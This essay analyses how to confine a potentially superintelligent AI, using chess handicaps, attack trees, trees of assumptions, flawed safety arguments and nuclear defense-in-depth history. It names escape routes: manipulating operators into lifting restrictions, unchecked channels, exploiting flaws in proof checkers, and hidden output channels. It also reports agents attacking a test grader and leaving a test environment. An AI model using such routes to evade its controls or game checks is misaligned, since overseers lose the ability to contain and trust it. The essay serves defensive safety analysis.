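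MIRI's dialogue gives the example of a company that stores its users' passwords in a file and has to assume that nobody can read it. Hiding the file more cleverly would mean trying to outwit the attacker. If the company instead stores a one-way hash of each password (a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but not easily unscramble), reading the file doesn't give an attacker the passwords. The company no longer has to assume that the file stays secret. It now relies on the hash being hard to reverse, and on users not choosing passwords that an attacker can guess.

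### Handicaps in chess

A handicap can offset some of the stronger side's skill, even when that side can still win. In January 2016, the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, who started each game with a different advantage, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one.

Bigger handicaps can reverse the result. Strong human players can easily beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, if it starts without its queen. But another program, LeelaQueenOdds, usually beats humans with the same handicap, including strong players who can beat Stockfish that way. Stockfish is normally the better program, but Leela may do better without a queen because it is better at exploiting human mistakes.

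Anyone who had measured the value of a queen handicap only in games against Stockfish would have greatly overestimated the protection it gives. Defenders would face a harder version of this problem with superintelligence, because they can restrict its computing power or tools but can't play practice games against it to find out how large the handicap has to be. Chess also has fixed rules, so the program can't recover its queen during the game. An AI system might recover something its operators had withheld, for example by persuading one of them to return it.

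### Time, resources and physical limits

Intelligence is also different from power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. His objection appears in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Capability is only one of the six conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki discuss for an AI system to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. The others are autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards.

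Physical limits apply to every agent. A superintelligence can't send a signal faster than light or run a computer without energy. It may also have to wait for experiments. If a project needs n experiments in sequence and each takes time e, then:

- total time ≥ n × e

Fifty one-week experiments run one after another take at least 50 weeks, even if thinking takes no time. A better scientist might learn the same from ten experiments, which would still take ten weeks. It could also run some at the same time if it had enough equipment, or replace some with simulations. Experiments still limit how fast a superintelligence can learn, but nobody knows how few it would need to run in sequence.

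Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny these limits. According to their website, their book addresses both the laws of physics and the time needed to develop decisive technology. The Spectator reports that they also expect a new superintelligence would probably need human cooperation at first, and might manipulate people to get it. Physical limits do little to prevent manipulation, because sending a persuasive message takes very little energy or time.

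### How small can a useful interface be?

People who agree about tic-tac-toe can still disagree about AI, because a real computer is never confined to the logical game. Yudkowsky points out that a program playing tic-tac-toe could in principle use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. *Rich domain* ranks several settings from narrow to rich: chess and Go as purely logical games, tic-tac-toe on a real computer, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

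The main disagreement is therefore about the interface between an AI system and the world. If people can make the real interface of a useful system nearly as small as the game's, extra intelligence may help it little. Arbital describes narrowing an oracle's options this far as a central difficulty for one approach to building oracles, and people would also have to know that they had succeeded.

A drug company could give an AI system any of these interfaces:

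| What the system can output | What the company gains | What it has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematical statement is provable | A yes or a no | Hidden channels, and harm from acting on the answer |
| One of 100 experiments approved by scientists | A better choice of experiment | Harm from any sequence of approved experiments |
| The design of a new molecule | A possible drug nobody had thought of | Every serious harm the molecule could cause |
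| Unlimited advice to laboratory staff | Help with almost any problem | Everything the staff might do after reading it |

Each step makes the system more useful but gives the company more to rule out. The second interface already allows far more possibilities than tic-tac-toe. Scientists can read through 100 experiments, but if the system chooses ten times, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible sequences. The scientists would need a general argument that the approved experiments are safe in any combination.

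People would want a superintelligence mainly for answers they couldn't find themselves, and those are often the answers they are least able to judge. An air conditioner would be valuable to an 11th-century householder because it uses facts the householder doesn't know, which is also why the householder couldn't have predicted it. If people accepted only plans they already understood, they would lose many of the benefits.

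This conflict is weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a very large number can be difficult, but anyone with a computer can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. A mathematical proof is similar if people have stated the theorem correctly. A superintelligence could be very useful for such tasks through a narrow interface. Most of what companies and governments want from AI is harder to check. A new drug can take years to test, and no test can confirm all the effects of an economic policy before a government adopts it.

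Yudkowsky suggests that a system should wait for an operator to approve each new capability before using it. The operator would then not have to notice danger and press a stop button in time, so the system's speed would matter much less. But the operator has to understand the request, and the system's explanation may be the only one available. The system could also use the request to try to persuade the operator.

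### Confined from the start or already at large

People have the best chance of keeping a system's interface narrow before the system has acted outside it. At that stage, they choose the system's hardware, its possible outputs and how many questions it can answer. They can also turn it off without having to search for copies. The system can test a plan on the outside world only through channels that they may be watching. But a model trained on much of the internet already knows a great deal about people and computers.

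A proof about a system's original container no longer helps once the system is outside it, even if the proof was correct. The system can then use every interface of the computers it runs on and reach anyone who reads its messages. It can earn money, find more hardware and run experiments without its developers knowing. Defenders can't close a channel on a machine they haven't found. The system still needs electricity and networks, but shutting them off may also cut off people who depend on them.

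Many AI systems in 2026 fit neither description. Companies connect them to the internet, email and programming tools from the beginning because customers want help with real work. The systems remain on known computers, where their owners can usually switch them off, but their interfaces allow far more actions than tic-tac-toe does. A developer that limited its own system to yes-or-no answers would be safer from that system, but this would not protect it from a competitor's less restricted system.

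## How far the attack tree can be repaired

Defenders can list the assumptions their own defense relies on, even though they cannot list every attack that a superintelligence might find. They can then draw a tree whose root is the failure of the defense and whose branches are the ways those assumptions could be false. This tree can make up for attacks missing from the attack tree if those attacks would have to get past the defense and the defense is unlikely to fail.

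### One barrier across every route

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts put the chance of takeover by a route in their attack tree at 2%, and by a route missing from it at 20%. If at most one of the two can happen, the total risk is 22%. Perfectly blocking every route in the tree would still leave a 20% risk, or more if the attacker switched to a missing route.

Now suppose the defenders put one barrier across all the routes, drawn or not, and it fails 10% of the time:

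- remaining risk = (2% + 20%) × 0.10 = 2.2%

This imperfect barrier does far better than perfect blocks on the drawn routes. But a superhuman attacker might raise its failure rate to 70%:

- remaining risk = (2% + 20%) × 0.70 = 15.4%

The failure rate here is the chance that the barrier fails against an attacker who would otherwise have taken over. It affects the result more than the estimate for the drawn routes does, because it multiplies the whole 22%. If the analysts had put the drawn routes at 4% instead of 2%, the remaining risk with a 10% failure rate would rise only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Raising the failure rate from 10% to 70% would multiply the remaining risk by seven.

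Past performance does not measure this conditional rate, which concerns attackers capable of taking over the world. Suppose the barrier stops all 300 attacks in a test by attackers who lack that capability. If it failed against 1% of such attacks, it would have only about a 5% chance of stopping all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1% for attackers like those in the test. They could repeat the test with increasingly strong AI attackers. A rising failure rate would be a warning, but a flat one would offer limited reassurance, because the next attacker might be the first to find a flaw that the others had missed.

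A real barrier may also leave some routes uncovered. If it covers the drawn routes but only half of the missing ones, the remaining risk with a 10% failure rate is:

- (2% + 10%) × 0.10 + 10% = 11.2%

Most of that risk comes from routes that do not pass through the barrier. If the barrier only confines an AI system to a data center, Handover is one of these routes.

### A tree of assumptions

Suppose an AI system is confined to a company's data center, where it is allowed to read the files in one folder and send reports to a few employees. The root of the attack tree is the system having an effect it was not supposed to have. The root is an OR node with five children, and the table gives an illustrative probability of each child for an ordinary attacker and for a superhuman one.

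| Branch | The defense fails if | Ordinary attacker | Superhuman attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | The system uses a connection that nobody checks | 3% | 30% |
| Specification | The system obeys every rule and still causes the harm | 2% | 20% |
| Trusted base | A component that enforces or verifies the rules has a flaw the system can use | 0.5% | 10% |
| Operators | A person with authority lifts or bypasses a restriction | 2% | 25% |
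| Upkeep | A later change opens a gap that nobody notices | 3% | 20% |
| Whole tree | At least one of these happens | 10% | 70% |

If the branches are independent and have probabilities p₁ to p₅, the last row is:

- 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each branch divides further. The trusted base could fail because a chip has a flaw or because a proof checker accepts an invalid proof. The company can turn the proof-checker leaf into an AND node by buying another, independently written checker, since both would then have to accept the same invalid proof. In the upkeep branch, an engineer has to add a connection AND the next inspection has to miss it.

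The trusted base can include components that nobody thinks of as part of the defense. Kang and Kim point out that in a test of an AI system, the program that grades the answers acts as a verifier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the grader before anything else.

Upkeep requires someone to be responsible for the rules as well as for enforcing them. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe how AI companies enforce their access rules, lists of approved commands, automated security tests and sandboxes, but not who writes the policy behind each one. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they could approve a hundred reasonable changes without noticing that the combined effect was to weaken the defense. Companies may have assigned responsibility for these policies privately, and a manager can check by trying to write a name beside every leaf of the tree.

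The order of the branches depends on the attacker. Operators rank below upkeep against an ordinary attacker but above it against a superhuman one, because a persuasive system can manipulate operators instead of waiting for one to be careless. The trusted base ranks last against both attackers, but its probability grows twentyfold from the ordinary attacker to the superhuman one, the largest increase of any branch. AI systems have already found faults in the Lean proof checker that its developers had missed.

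### Is the list of assumptions complete?

The new tree may be missing branches too. Defenders could draw a third tree of the ways the second might be incomplete, but that tree could also have gaps, as could every tree after it.

If a defense must work whenever its stated assumptions are true, then any failure means that at least one of them is false. A tree with those assumptions at its top level therefore covers every failure, even if nobody can imagine the attack. An attack tree can be complete in this way only if it includes a node labeled "other", which gives engineers nothing to inspect, whereas they can check an assumption such as "every connection is on the list".

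This answer has two limits. First, an argument in ordinary language may rely on an unstated assumption. Writing it as a formal proof helps, because the proof fails without the missing premise. Second, the top level of the tree is complete, but the levels below it may not be. An engineer who tries to think of every way the list of connections could be wrong is again listing possibilities. For example, the service that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment clearly belongs under channels, but a tree with that branch could still have omitted the service.

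The new list is still easier to work with than a list of attacks. It is shorter, and defenders can shorten it further by removing a cable, for example, whereas they can't stop a superintelligence from thinking of an attack. Like the list of channels discussed earlier, it mostly covers things that people built and can inspect. The operators are the main exception, since the company did not design its employees and can't inspect their minds.

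Mathematicians face a similar regress over whether the theory behind a proof is consistent. A stronger theory can prove its consistency, but Kang and Kim note that the stronger theory must then be proved consistent in one that is stronger still. They still consider verification worthwhile, because all the proofs then rely on one shared unproved claim instead of a new one for each program. AI companies can get some of this benefit by using the same well-studied chips and proof checkers, though each still has to examine its own connections and staff.

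The regress therefore rules out certainty, but the second tree can still be better than the first. A defender has made real progress if the remaining uncertainty is about a list of cables rather than about what an attacker might think of.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument can also fail because its reasoning is bad. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how this limits very low estimates of risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The probability people need is:

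- P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, then the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Serious mistakes are probably more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One study of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error,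 the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

That study was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space, but people could only observe a world in which their own planet had survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument. Their new estimate of the risk was still extremely low. *Probing the Improbable* also influenced legal writing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed, and suggests that this chance is one in 10 or one in 100.

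A flaw in a safety argument matters more when there is an attacker. A physicist's mistake does not make a collider more dangerous, so P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, can stay small. But a superintelligence would look for the mistake and use it. If the argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the superintelligence succeeded half the time when it was, the one-in-a-billion estimate would become about one in 2,000. To claim a lower risk, a company has to show that its argument is less likely to be flawed.

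Independent arguments can lower the limit. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. They should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they were stable and uncharged, the long lives of certain stars showed that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. Someone arguing that a confined AI system is safe could similarly cite a proof that its actions are limited and, in case the proof is wrong, its computer's lack of network hardware. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. If the arguments could share a mistake, much of this gain would be lost.

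Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the one-in-a-billion figure. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### How nuclear engineers dealt with missing accidents

Nuclear engineers have argued about incomplete trees for half a century. In the 1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. According to a 2016 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the lower figure would mean waiting about 700,000 times the age of the universe for an accident. Officials recognized that these estimates were far too optimistic, largely because nobody could estimate how often one cause would disable several systems.

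The 1975 Reactor Safety Study did much better by using fault trees and event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They called it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts instead needed to give reasonable assurance that the missing accidents added little to the risk.

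The reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could do this for a whole reactor. Some thought the missing accidents would raise the estimated risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few surprises. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

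Six months later, operators at Three Mile Island misread an instrument during a small leak of cooling water and switched off the pumps they needed. The 1975 study's tree did not include that sequence, but it did point to the right part of the plant, because the study had identified small leaks as a more serious danger than people had thought. Lewis and colleagues had complained in their review that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

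Regulators usually guard against overlooked accidents with defense in depth, which means several layers of protection in case one fails. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to armies that relied on several defensive lines instead of a single strong one. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the regulator, describes two views of how many layers a plant needs.

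Structuralists ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and add protection for that case. They require a containment building and an emergency plan however unlikely the calculations make an accident seem. In effect, they use the layers to guard against an incomplete model. Rationalists first calculate the risk and its uncertainty, then add enough layers to compensate for that uncertainty. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards notes that a rationalist might conceivably approve a reactor with no containment building.

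Three Mile Island partly supports both sides. The containment building prevented a large release of radioactive material during an accident missing from the model, as a structuralist would have hoped. But the model's results on the danger of small leaks could have helped prevent the accident, while asking for more layers would not have shown the regulator where to look. Structuralist rules had also failed to cover some important accidents, which analysts found by drawing the trees.

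Fukushima is a harder case for both approaches. The plant had backup power after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled layers that were supposed to back each other up. Counting layers is therefore not enough, and somebody has to study what could defeat them together. But a rationalist who sized the defenses from the accepted estimates would have made them too weak. *Fukushima, Defense-In-Depth, and Risk-Based-Regulation* (2011), a blog post from the weeks after the accident, says that nobody had considered a 15-meter tsunami there "credible". The general danger was known, since American analysts had studied accidents caused by earthquakes and floods as early as 1990.

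The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* concludes that the Fukushima accident reinforced the importance of defense in depth. The portable pumps that American plants bought afterward fit the structuralist view.

The 1999 paper proposes a compromise in which regulators always require the main layers and use the model to decide on smaller measures. They set a fixed rule for anything the model leaves out. For example, fire models at the time left out smoke damage, so plants might need barriers to stop smoke from spreading even though nobody could calculate their benefit. Regulators can't tell from either view when there are enough layers, and the Electric Power Research Institute was still presenting both in 2020.

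The compromise suits AI systems. Regardless of a company's calculations, a regulator could require limits on access and a tested way to manage without the system. The company could then use its tree of assumptions to decide how much to spend on each branch. But AI companies have less basis for their calculations than nuclear engineers did. Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, said about 40 years later that the Reactor Safety Study had captured every important accident sequence. An AI system, unlike a reactor, might search for the sequences that analysts missed.

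### Ten developers

A defense has to work at every developer whose AI system could take over. Each developer adds a child to the OR node at the root, so the chance of a gap grows with their number. If each of n developers maintains the defense with reliability r in a given year, and their failures are independent:

- chance of at least one gap = 1 − rⁿ

If ten developers are each 95% reliable in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one gap that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over five years, the chance rises to about 92% if the years are also independent. To keep the one-year chance down to 5%, each developer would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

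A gap does not guarantee a takeover, because there may be no AI system able to use it at the time. It is also doubtful that the developers' failures are independent. If the only possible cause of failure were a flaw in software that all ten bought from the same vendor, the chance of at least one gap would fall to 5%, but any gap would affect all ten at once.

The calculation holds only if all ten developers adopt the defense. If one refuses, a gap is certain, and the other nine cannot change that by improving their own systems. They could still make a takeover harder by protecting what an escaped system would need, such as computing power.

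### Using the repaired tree

The tree's first use is to rank assumptions. With the values in the superhuman column above, the defense fails 70% of the time. Removing every flaw from the trusted base would lower that rate only to 66%. Closing every unchecked channel would lower it to 57%, and halving all five branches would lower it to 43%. On these numbers, proving its software correct would be a poor use of a company's whole budget.

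The tree also gives testers specific things to check. Someone told to "break into the system" may try familiar attacks, but a leaf such as "an engineer adds a connection and nobody updates the list" gives them a particular failure to look for. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions of small, common failures with what happens. If the company expects 3 out of 100 access rules to lapse each year and an inspector finds 12, it learns before any disaster that its estimate for upkeep is almost certainly too low.

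Finally, the company can compare designs. Suppose a narrower interface would halve the probabilities for channels and specification. With the superhuman figures, the failure rate would fall from 70% to 59%. If the company has misjudged its operators but would use the same people under both designs, the mistake affects both equally. The narrower design would still have the lower failure rate, though the margin would be different.

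Some researchers doubt that anyone should attach numbers to such a tree. Carlucci and colleagues rejected probability models for loss of control because it has no catastrophic precedents, no established breakdown into steps, and no reliable measurements of what AI systems tend to do. In reply to a similar worry, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. For reactors, Lewis and colleagues accepted expert guesses about individual steps if the analysts labeled them clearly, but warned of major errors where nobody had any experience. Even without good data, they thought the trees were useful for showing how accidents could unfold and for guiding research.

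They advised against using the trees to calculate absolute risks unless there was enough data, and the history of the 1975 study shows why. In 1974, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The comparison suggested a precision that the study's highly uncertain estimates didn't have. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and newspapers reported that the whole study was unreliable. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, and the study's warning about small leaks would have been useful there.
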